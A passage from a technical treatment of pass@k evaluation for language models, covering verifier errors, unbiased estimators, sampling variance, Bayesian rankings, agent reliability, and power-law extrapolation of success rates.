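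Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how far an imperfect verifier can take a user. Suppose that it accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A single attempt then passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the user submits a random answer from those that passed, the chance that it is correct is

selected accuracy = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

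The first factor, tp/s, is the share of passing answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on k. The second factor is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as k grows. More attempts therefore can't raise the product above tp/s. The table shows the result for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| p | pass@1,000 | Selected accuracy at k = 1,000 |
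|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 51% |
| 0.005 | 99.3% | 9% |

The same verifier is nearly perfect on easy problems and almost useless on hard ones, where wrong answers greatly outnumber correct ones. Sampling many attempts is meant to help with those hard problems.

Researchers have since tried to raise the ceiling by combining verifiers. According to *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026), a 2025 method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues closes part of the gap by combining several weak verifiers. *FUSE* (2026) proposes a way to combine verifiers without labelled examples. These methods work best when the verifiers make different mistakes, but verifiers often make the same ones. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

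More judges can make selection worse. If each judge has a 70% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three independent judges accepts it 78% of the time. Extra judges lower the ceiling whenever they raise the ratio of false acceptances to true ones. In Iyengar's data, this happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Iyengar therefore recommends measuring p, t and f on a small labelled sample, then using the formula to divide the budget between attempts and checks. On new problems, this method scored within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

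### Wrong answers that pass

Verifier errors also distort pass@k, because a benchmark's tests can accept wrong answers. A problem that the model can't solve counts as solved if the tests accept even one wrong answer. If each attempt has probability f of being wrongly accepted, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| f | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
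|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A verifier that lets through one wrong answer in a thousand is excellent for measuring pass@1 and unreliable for measuring pass@1,000.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this kind of error in code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took programs that passed HumanEval's unit tests and ran them on HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same problems. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

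Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For some of these models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so resampling until a program passes can't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many attempts the model makes.

The share of false successes also grew with k. The model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so later successes come from harder problems, where more of the passing programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a benefit of 1 to a correct program and a penalty of 4 to a wrong one that passed. For all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they tested this way, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer, even with no penalty for extra attempts. With a smaller penalty for wrong programs, the best limit was much higher for some models.

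On HumanEval+ and two other programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests if a stronger model wrote it. This is consistent with the result for weaker models, which write many more wrong programs, so wrong ones can still make up a larger share of those that pass. For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar attributes the pattern to how the acceptance threshold is set, which an evaluator could adjust. Unit tests have no such threshold, so the remedy is to write better tests.

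### Lucky guesses

A correct final answer can also come from a guess. AIME answers are always integers from 0 to 999, and the prompt in *EntroCoT* (2026), for example, tells the model this. A uniform guess over that range has p = 0.001 of being correct. On a 30-problem test, guessing this way would solve about two problems at k = 64 and 19 at k = 1,000. Real guesses aren't uniform, so the rate will be higher on some problems and lower on others.

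In Wu and colleagues' test with 13,312 attempts, Qwen3-4B reached the correct final answer on some problems it hadn't solved in 1,024. GPT-5 compared the reasoning with human-written solutions and rejected all of these new successes as invalid.

Wen and colleagues tried to exclude correct guesses by having a language model judge the reasoning. To test such judges, Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer correct. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges accepted the altered solutions as often as the originals, one at 93% and the other at 98%. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference to the acceptance rates.

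A guess is a worse fault than one wrong number in an otherwise sound solution, so these judges might still reject many guesses. Requiring them to approve the reasoning lowered scores by an average of 19.7 percentage points for the older Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to judges mostly following the final answer, which newer models usually get right. At high k, it is safer to use problems that are hard to guess, and to read the successful attempts on any problem with a success rate close to that of guessing.

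### Faulty tests and answer keys

Verifiers also reject correct answers. If a verifier rejects half of them at random, p falls by half. For a problem with p = 0.05, this cuts pass@1 from 5% to 2.5% but lowers pass@100 only from 99.4% to 92%. Random false rejections therefore lower scores proportionally more at low k, unlike false acceptances, which do the most damage at high k. More attempts can't help if the verifier rejects every correct answer.

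Brown and colleagues found faults in three of the benchmarks they used in 2024:

| Benchmark | Fault | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Tests gave inconsistent results on the same solution | 11.3% |
| CodeContests | Tests rejected a solution listed as correct | 35 of 122 |
| GSM8K | The answer key was wrong | at least 1 of 128 |

Some CodeContests problems have several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out, such as a zero where the number must be positive. Brown and colleagues got similar results on SWE-bench Lite after removing the faulty problems.

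Llama-3-70B-Instruct never matched the wrong GSM8K answer key in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem in the sample that was scored as unsolved for that model. The weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct occasionally matched the key, so it got credit for wrong answers.

Problems that a strong model never solves are therefore a good place to look for mistakes. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all 100 of its attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In the company's example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. One grader had rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After a researcher fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive agent software, the score rose to 95%.

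### Attempts that affect one another

Attempts stay independent when the software reuses the model's stored computations for a prompt, because it still samples new tokens each time. If a cache returns a whole earlier response, or every attempt uses the same random seed, the attempts repeat one another.

When agents are tested, attempts on the same machine may not be independent, because the machine can affect the success rate. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Suppose an agent solves a problem 40% of the time on a fast machine and never on a slow one, and an evaluator is equally likely to get either. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 50% if they all run on the same machine,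 but 89% if each runs on its own randomly chosen machine. The average success rate is 20% in both cases, so pass@1 would not reveal the difference.

Starting every attempt from a clean copy of the environment prevents files left by one attempt from affecting another, and spreading attempts over several machines and days reduces the effect of shared conditions. If some dependence remains, the average success rate still estimates pass@1 for the tested mix of conditions, but less precisely than the number of attempts suggests. An evaluator can also report how many problems the model solved at least once in its k attempts, and describe the conditions, without claiming that the formula applies.

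Agents that remember earlier attempts or retry after seeing an error message need different treatment because their chance of success, p, changes from one try to the next. The evaluator can report the share of problems solved within a fixed number of tries, keeping the tries in order, or count a whole sequence, such as a first try and up to five retries, as one attempt. If every sequence starts fresh, pass@k then works as usual, with k as the number of sequences.

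In both cases, evaluators should report what feedback the agent received. An agent that sees error messages from its own tests is working as it would for a user. If the messages come from the benchmark's hidden tests, they give the agent information about the correct answers, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do without that information.

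## Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

For each problem, an evaluator has only the number of attempts sampled, n, and the number the verifier accepted, c. Evaluators compute pass@k from these counts in three ways, which can give different scores.

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw exactly k attempts per problem and record whether any succeeded. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis tasks, does this with three attempts per task, and *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, uses the same procedure. The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1.

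The plug-in estimate puts the observed success rate c/n into the formula for pass@k, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. It uses every attempt, but it is too low on average when k is above 1.

Chen and colleagues instead drew more attempts than they needed, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100, and computed

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. This estimate is unbiased and less noisy than one made by drawing exactly k samples.

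### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem, two succeed, and the evaluator wants pass@5. The ten attempts can form C(10, 5) = 252 different groups of five. Eight attempts failed, so C(8, 5) = 56 of these groups contain only failures. The other 196 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 196/252, or 77.8%. The plug-in estimate from the same data is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%.

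The formula therefore averages the results of the "draw exactly k" experiment over every possible group of k recorded attempts. This average is unbiased because any five attempts, picked without looking at their results, contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5. All 252 groups have this same expected result, so their average does too, even though the groups overlap.

Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The chance of exactly c successes in n attempts is C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c). Multiplying C(n, c) by C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) gives C(n − k, c), so the expected share of groups with no success is

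Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c) = (1 − p)^k × Σ C(n − k, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−k−c),

with both sums running over c from 0 to n − k. The last sum adds up the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, so it equals 1. That leaves (1 − p)^k, the true chance that k attempts all fail.

Computing the formula directly can cause numerical errors, because C(200, 100) is already about 9 × 10^58. A stable version avoids the large numbers:

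estimated pass@k = 1 − Π (1 − k/i), for i from n − c + 1 to n.

It works by calculating the probability that all c successes fall outside a random group of k of the n attempts. The first success falls outside the group with probability 1 − k/n. If it does, the second falls outside with probability 1 − k/(n − 1), and so on. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, the probability that both successes fall outside is (1 − 5/10) × (1 − 5/9) = 2/9, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 2/9, or 77.8% again.

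*HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, gives a short Python function for this. The function first checks whether n − c is less than k and, if so, returns a score of 1, since there are too few failures to fill a group of k. But if someone asks for pass@10 after drawing only five attempts, n − c is always less than k, so the function gives every problem a perfect score, even those with no successes. The formula is undefined in this case because its denominator, C(5, 10), is zero. The evaluation library Scorio instead raises an error unless k is between 1 and n. Estimating pass@k for k above n requires further assumptions about how p varies across problems.

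### Right on average, or closer this time?

If p is really 0.2, the true pass@5 is 67.2%. An evaluator who sees two successes in ten attempts would then get exactly the right answer from the plug-in estimate and 77.8% from the unbiased formula. The advantage of the unbiased formula appears only over repeated experiments:

| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance if p = 0.2 | Unbiased formula | Plug-in |
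|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | over 99% | over 96% |
| Average | | 67.2% | 59.4% |

One success fewer than expected lowers the plug-in estimate by 26 points, while one more raises it by only 16, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Random errors in c/n therefore raise the average estimated chance of failure and lower the average estimate of pass@k. Averaging p across problems first causes the opposite error because it removes real variation in p, whereas the plug-in estimate adds variation that comes only from sampling.

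Chen and colleagues describe the plug-in estimate as drawing k attempts from the n recorded ones with replacement, so the same failure can count as two attempts. They found that the estimate was still too low even when n was more than five times k. In the example above, raising n from 10 to 25 lifts the average plug-in estimate from 59.4% to 64.0%, so a model can seem to improve just because the evaluator sampled it more.

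The plug-in estimate can still be slightly more accurate on a single problem. In this example, its root-mean-square error is 28.4 percentage points, against 28.9 for the unbiased formula. But a benchmark averages many problems, which reduces random error without reducing bias. Over a hundred such problems, the root-mean-square error is 8.3 points for the plug-in estimate and 2.9 for the unbiased formula.

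The plug-in estimate of the all-k success rate, (c/n)^k, has the opposite bias. It is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu explain. The unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k samples that contain only successes. With p = 0.8, n = 10 and k = 5, the true rate is 32.8% and the plug-in estimate averages 40.6%.

Multiplying observed failure rates gives an unbiased estimate when each rate comes from separate attempts. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), for example, estimates the chance that at least one of k different agents solves a task if each runs once. It calculates each agent's failure rate from that agent's own attempts, multiplies the rates, and subtracts the product from 1.

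### How many attempts to draw

The noise in the unbiased estimate depends on how much the groups of k overlap. Let w(r) be the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r attempts, which is C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k). Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance for one problem is

Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], for r from 1 to k.

Two groups of k attempts that share r attempts contain 2k − r different attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). If the groups shared none, this probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The bracket is the difference between these two probabilities.

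At k = 1, two groups coincide with probability 1/n, and the variance is p(1 − p)/n, as for any observed success rate. At k = n there is only one group, so the variance is that of a single yes-or-no result, (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n). It is largest when the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem in n attempts.

For k = 5 and p = 0.2, the standard error (the square root of the variance) falls like this:

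| Attempts per problem | One problem | Average of 100 such problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 28.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 19.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 11.8 points | 1.2 points |

Going from five attempts to ten cuts the standard error by 38%, whereas doubling a sample normally cuts it by 29%. Splitting the ten attempts into two separate groups of five would give only the 29% reduction. For large n, *MaP* (2025) gives a simpler approximation to the standard error for one problem, k(1 − p)^(k−1) × √(p(1 − p)/n). This approximation is accurate at n = 50 (11.6 points) but too low at n = 10 (25.9 points).

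*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that two to four times k attempts per problem are enough to estimate pass@k. For MBPP, a programming benchmark that the paper counts as 974 problems, it reports worst-case 95% margins of 1.4 and 2.0 points in two settings. But these margins shrink with the square root of the number of problems. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the same settings would give margins of about 8 and 11 points, so a small benchmark can need far more attempts per problem.

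Problems need not all get the same number of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) shows that, for a plug-in estimate with a large budget, the variance is lowest when each problem gets attempts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. Problems with p = 1/(2k), or 0.005 for pass@100, therefore get the most attempts. Easy problems need few because the model will almost certainly solve them within k tries.

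In practice p is unknown, and using early results to decide when to stop sampling can introduce a new bias. If an evaluator samples until the first success and then reports c/n, a problem with p = 0.2 gets an average score of 40% instead of 20%. Meir and colleagues recommend dropping problems once they are solved, so as to solve as many as possible on a limited budget, but the simple formulas give biased estimates on data collected this way. Fixing n in advance is safer, as is using a statistical model that accounts for how the attempts were chosen.

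### The problems are a sample too

More attempts reduce only one kind of noise. If the benchmark's problems stand for a larger class, such as all competition mathematics, then another set of problems would have given a different score. With M problems drawn at random, Milletarì and Kundu's analysis gives

variance of the score = (variance of true pass@k between problems + average variance from attempts) / M.

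Extra attempts shrink the second term in the brackets but don't change the first. The first term reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model always solves half the problems within k attempts and never solves the other half. In that case, with 128 problems, the choice of problems contributes a standard error of √(0.25/128), or 4.4 percentage points, however many attempts the evaluator draws.

A common mistake is to treat all the attempts as independent evidence. In a simulation, Milletarì and Kundu gave each of 20 tasks a random success probability and made 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as if they came from 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct figure was 7.3. The incorrect standard error kept shrinking as they added attempts, even though there were still only 20 tasks.

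If a score describes only these particular problems, its error bar has to include only the noise from attempts, which can be made as small as desired by running more of them. If the score is used to estimate performance on similar problems, the error bar must also include the variation from the choice of problems. That calculation assumes that the problems are a random sample, and more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

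The bootstrap is a practical way to estimate an interval by resampling the data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses it on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks for agents with 20 runs per task. Each resample draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 results for every task drawn. The spread of scores across many resamples reflects noise from both the choice of tasks and the individual attempts. Resampling only the attempts would miss the noise from the choice of tasks and, for k > 1, would centre the resampled pass@k scores on the biased plug-in estimate.

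When two models attempt the same problems, the evaluator should compare them problem by problem. A hard set of problems lowers both scores, so taking the difference removes much of the noise from the choice of problems. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts how many tasks an agent gains and loses between two settings, treating a task as solved only if the agent solves it on every run. It then uses McNemar's test to check whether the imbalance could be due to chance. With 20 gains and 8 losses, for example, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 4% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

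### What zero successes can show

If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, the pass@k estimate is zero for every k up to n, but the model's probability p of solving the problem on a single attempt may still be above zero. The chance of n failures is (1 − p)^n, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. So 100 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with p as high as about 3%.

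This matters more for pass@k than for pass@1, because a small p can become a large pass@k. The highest pass@k compatible with no successes is 1 − 0.05^(k/n):

| Attempts drawn, all failures | Highest compatible pass@k |
|---|---|
| n = k | 95% |
| n = 2k | 78% |
| n = 4k | 53% |
| n = 10k | 26% |
| n = 100k | 3% |

Even the recommended 2k to 4k attempts therefore give little information about pass@k on a single problem that the model never solved. The benchmark average remains unbiased, because the model will solve other problems with equally low p by luck, and their estimates will be too high. But lists of "unsolvable" problems call for caution, including the counts of problems with a success rate of exactly zero in the debate about reinforcement learning.

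The usual error bar hides this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu point out that putting c/n into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero whenever a model fails or passes every attempt.

Several problems together can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. In *DMAIC-Bench*, the agent GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of one type. At 95% confidence, three failures on a single task are compatible with p as high as 63%. But if all 54 attempts were independent, the average p over the 18 tasks is below about 5.4% at the same confidence level.

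### Bayesian estimates and model rankings

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of p instead of by pass@k. Their method, Bayes@N, starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before any attempts, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible, the estimate after c successes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2). After ten failures in ten attempts, the estimate is 8.3% with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, while the raw success rate would be 0% with an estimated standard error of zero. The method can also handle partial credit.

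The benchmark average of this estimate is a fixed linear function of ordinary accuracy, so it ranks models exactly as pass@1 does. The method adds a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability given the prior and the data. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

One study tested how many attempts per question it takes for model rankings to settle, using eleven models and four mathematics competitions. It resampled 80 attempts per question 100,000 times, each time recording how many attempts it took for the ranking to match the ranking from all 80 and stay that way. On HMMT 2025, this took 44.2 attempts on average when models were ranked by Bayes@N and 69.5 when they were ranked by the best of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8. On BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, 80 attempts were not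 enough to settle the ranking.

This comparison favours Bayes@N, because the reference ranking was based on average accuracy over the 80 attempts. It shows that pass@k is a slow way to find the model with the highest pass@1. But pass@k may still rank models correctly for a user who can make eight attempts, since rankings by pass@1 and pass@8 can legitimately differ.

The method gives up several things in return:

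- It estimates single-attempt success, so it doesn't tell a user how much further attempts would help.
- The uniform prior pulls scores towards 50%. With ten attempts per problem, an observed accuracy of 10% becomes 16.7%.
- The intervals cover these questions only, and leave out the noise from the choice of questions.

Using the same uniform prior for pass@k would work badly on hard problems. After ten failures in ten attempts, it would still give an expected pass@5 of 31%.

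In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) instead estimate the distribution of p from the benchmark itself. They fit a mixture of beta distributions, which range between 0 and 1, to the success counts on all the problems, then use it to calculate pass@k and the all-k success rate for any k. Their intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of problems. On data from 104 combinations of model and benchmark, they compared this method with the unbiased formulas for the all-k success rate and for the average of pass@1 to pass@k. The unbiased formulas were more accurate in all six comparisons when n was at least k, so Tironi and colleagues recommend them in that case and use the fitted distribution for intervals and when k is larger than n. With 30 problems and five attempts at each, their 95% intervals at k = 60 were 25 to 30 points wide.

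Some models are hard to rank without more data, whichever method an evaluator uses. In a simulation by Hariri and colleagues, two models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 attempts per question, the better model came out ahead 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model.

The later ranking study by Hariri and colleagues, on the same four competitions, also compared 72 ranking methods, including voting rules and methods from chess ratings. With all 80 attempts, between 19 and 34 of the methods gave the same order as average accuracy, depending on the competition. With one attempt per question, even the best method had a rank correlation of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the 80-attempt accuracy order on each competition. Collecting more attempts therefore brought rankings closer to that order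 than choosing a better ranking method did.

They also tried using one answer generated at temperature 0 as prior evidence. This reduced the variation in single-attempt rankings by 16% to 52%, though rankings that vary less can still repeat the same errors. Accuracy improved on three of the competitions but not on HMMT 2025. When they pooled all four, the correlation with the full ranking fell from 0.865 to 0.786.

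### Measuring the reliability of agents

Agent runs are expensive, so n is often small. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2% of another group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31.2% all three times. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error on the 54.2% is about 7 points. For a single task, three successes out of three are weak evidence that an agent will keep succeeding, because they are compatible with a p as low as 37%.

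Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* evaluates 15 agents on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It reports that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports a substantial gap between pass@k and the rate of success on all k attempts for every model tested.

A model can also become more reliable without solving many new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, which has about 100 tasks in each of five business scenarios. Training raised pass@1 in all five, by 3.9 to 14.5 points, but at k = 5 and k = 20 the 95% intervals for the difference in pass@k included zero. The estimated rates of success on all k attempts rose, which suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already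 solve.

Even on the 104 banking tasks, where average pass@1 rose the most, the observed success rate went down on 28 tasks and up on 69. For 46 tasks, the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about five such results in 104 comparisons, so most of these 46 changes were probably real.

### Counting test cases as attempts

The unbiased formula gives meaningless results if n counts the wrong thing. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises setting n to the number of unit tests for one submitted program and c to the number it passed. Suppose one program passes 4 of 10 tests and another passes 2 of 5. Both programs are wrong, and each passes 40% of its tests. With k = 5, the misused formula gives the first a score of 97.6% and the second 100%, because the second program fails only three tests, so any five must include a pass.

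Choosing five of one program's tests gives no information about what would happen if the model wrote five programs. In this example, the correct n is 1 and the correct c is 0, which is enough to estimate pass@1 but not pass@5.

In a simulated benchmark with eight attempts per task, the mistake raised pass@5 from 0–12.5% to 95.9–97.5%. This shows how large the error can get, but not how common it is in published evaluations. Test counts are misleading even without the formula. In a small trial on five real software issues, an agent's patches passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests, but only one of the five patches fully resolved its issue.

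### What to report

A pass@k score needs five figures or settings beside it:

- The k in the score. Milletarì and Kundu recommend giving pass@1, pass@k and the all-k success rate together.
- The number of attempts n at each problem, and the formula used. Publishing c for every problem as well lets readers compute pass@k for any k up to n.
- The temperature, along with any other sampling limits and whether the evaluator tuned them for this k.
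- The verifier, including its version and any threshold for passing. *Claw-Eval* gives each run a score between 0 and 1 and counts 0.75 as a pass. Its ranking of agents by all-3 success rate changed little for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80, but at 0.90 its correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.74.
- A 95% interval, stating whether it covers only the attempts or also the choice of problems.

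A complete report might read: "We estimate pass@10 at 61% on 164 problems, with a 95% interval of 54% to 68% from resampling whole problems. We sampled 40 attempts per problem at temperature 0.8, checked them with the HumanEval+ tests, and used the unbiased formula."

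## Predicting scores for more attempts than were sampled

The unbiased formula works only for k up to n, the number of attempts sampled per problem. An evaluator who has drawn 50 attempts per problem and wants pass@1,000 has to extrapolate, and the estimate depends mostly on problems that the model has hardly ever solved. Companies and regulators can use the same kind of forecast to estimate how often a widely used system will fail in some rare way.

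### Fast on each problem, slow on average

For one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. It falls exponentially with k, because every extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred.

Benchmark averages usually improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that the negative log of the pass rate, −log(pass@k), often follows a power law, a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants for one model on one benchmark. Under this law, each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(pass@k) by the same factor, so each further reduction by that factor takes more additional attempts than the last.

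In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that these two facts seem to conflict but showed that both hold in the same data. They used the 10,000 attempts that Brown and colleagues had sampled from each Pythia model on each of 128 MATH problems. The negative log pass rate fell exponentially with k on every problem, but for the average over the problems it fell roughly as a power law.

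This happens because p differs between problems. The model usually doesn't solve a problem until k reaches about 1/p, and soon after that it almost certainly has. After 100 attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below 0.01, and after 1,000 attempts, mostly those with p below 0.001. How fast the average improves depends on how many problems lie in each of these ranges. If the share of problems with p below 1/k shrinks as a power of k, the average failure rate does too, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

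### The same pass@1, different futures

The beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how p varies across the problems in a benchmark. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls how many problems have p close to zero. When α is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Here are three benchmarks, each with a pass@1 of 33%. In the first, every problem has p = 1/3. In the second, p follows Beta(1, 2), and in the third, it follows Beta(0.5, 1).

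| k | Every p = 1/3 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 98% | 83% | 73% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 97.2% |

The first row is not enough to predict the later ones. The gap also grows in relative terms. The third benchmark has 1.6 times as many unsolved problems as the second after ten attempts, and 14 times as many after 1,000.

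Each tenfold increase in k eventually divides the unsolved share by 10 in the second benchmark and by about 3.2, the square root of 10, in the third. So the exponent b is 1 in the second benchmark and 0.5 in the third, which equals α in both cases.

### The theorem about problems near zero

Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for any distribution, not just the beta. Suppose that, for small p, the density of problems is close to C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large k

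−log(pass@k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

Γ is the gamma function, a standard function that extends factorials to non-integers. For a given b, Γ(b) is just a number.

The proof starts from the average failure rate, which is the integral of (1 − p)^k times the density of p. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/k, so only the density near zero matters. For such small p, (1 − p)^k is almost exactly e^(−kp). Meir and colleagues give a short version of the remaining step, which substitutes z = kp:

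C × ∫ p^(b−1) × e^(−kp) dp = C × k^(−b) × ∫ z^(b−1) × e^(−z) dz = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

The last integral, from zero to infinity, is the definition of Γ(b). Since −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small, the failure rate and the negative log pass rate are nearly equal once pass@k is close to 100%. For Beta(0.5, 1), C and b are both 0.5, and the formula gives a failure rate of 8.9% at k = 100, compared with the exact value of 8.8%.

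The converse also holds. If the negative log pass rate follows a power law with exponent b at large k, the density of p near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1), provided that no problems have p exactly zero and the density doesn't oscillate wildly there. Any continuous density with a positive, finite value at zero gives b = 1. If the hardest problem has a p clearly above zero, the negative log pass rate falls exponentially rather than as a power law.

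This explains one exception in a second data set, taken from safety tests of several models, where the curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell faster than any power law. For this model, at least one attempt succeeded on every test item within the sampling limit, so the data had no group of items with extremely small p to slow the average's fall.

The theorem covers only large k. The curve that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the smallest Pythia model gives a pass@10,000 of 26%, far from the range where the approximation works, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why a power law fits that model.

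It also leaves open why so many benchmarks have the right density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people design benchmarks to have a spread of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to write about a result when it forms a clean power law. If the second reason matters much, power laws will be less common on new benchmarks than the published examples suggest.

### Extending a straight line

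In the most common forecast, the evaluator estimates pass@k for every k up to n, plots the negative log pass rate against k on logarithmic axes, fits a line by least squares and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues list four faults in this method:

- The points aren't independent, because they all come from the same counts of successes.
- They aren't equally precise, though ordinary least squares treats them as if they were. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard error is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100.
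- The true curve may not be a power law.
- If it is one, it may become one only at values of k that the evaluator never sampled.

The fourth fault is the hardest to notice, since the line can fit the available points well. Suppose that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on 90% of the problems and follows Beta(0.2, 1), which has many values near zero, on the other 10%. The first group dominates the score at small k, but the second supplies nearly all the failures at large k because its failure rate falls far more slowly. A line through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.6% of the problems will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.4%.

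### Fitting the spread of p

Another method is to estimate how p is distributed over the problems and calculate pass@k from that distribution. But a problem with no successes in n attempts may still have a p above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore grouped the problems by p and chose a distribution that matched the share of problems in each group. One group held all the problems with p below 1/n, which they could count even though they couldn't measure p for each one.

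In tests on subsets of artificial data with a known exponent, with fewer problems and fewer attempts, this method's error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line. Fitting a line required 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts to be equally accurate.

Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later criticised this method for treating the observed rate c/n as p when grouping problems, and for estimating the highest p on the benchmark with a formula borrowed from a different distribution. When they applied it to 10,000 artificial problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 100 attempts at each, the fitted distribution had far too many problems near zero. The method's forecasts tend to be too low at large k.

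Their replacement works directly with the counts. It averages the chance of c successes in n attempts over a beta distribution for p, which gives the beta-binomial likelihood,

Pr(c successes in n) = C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

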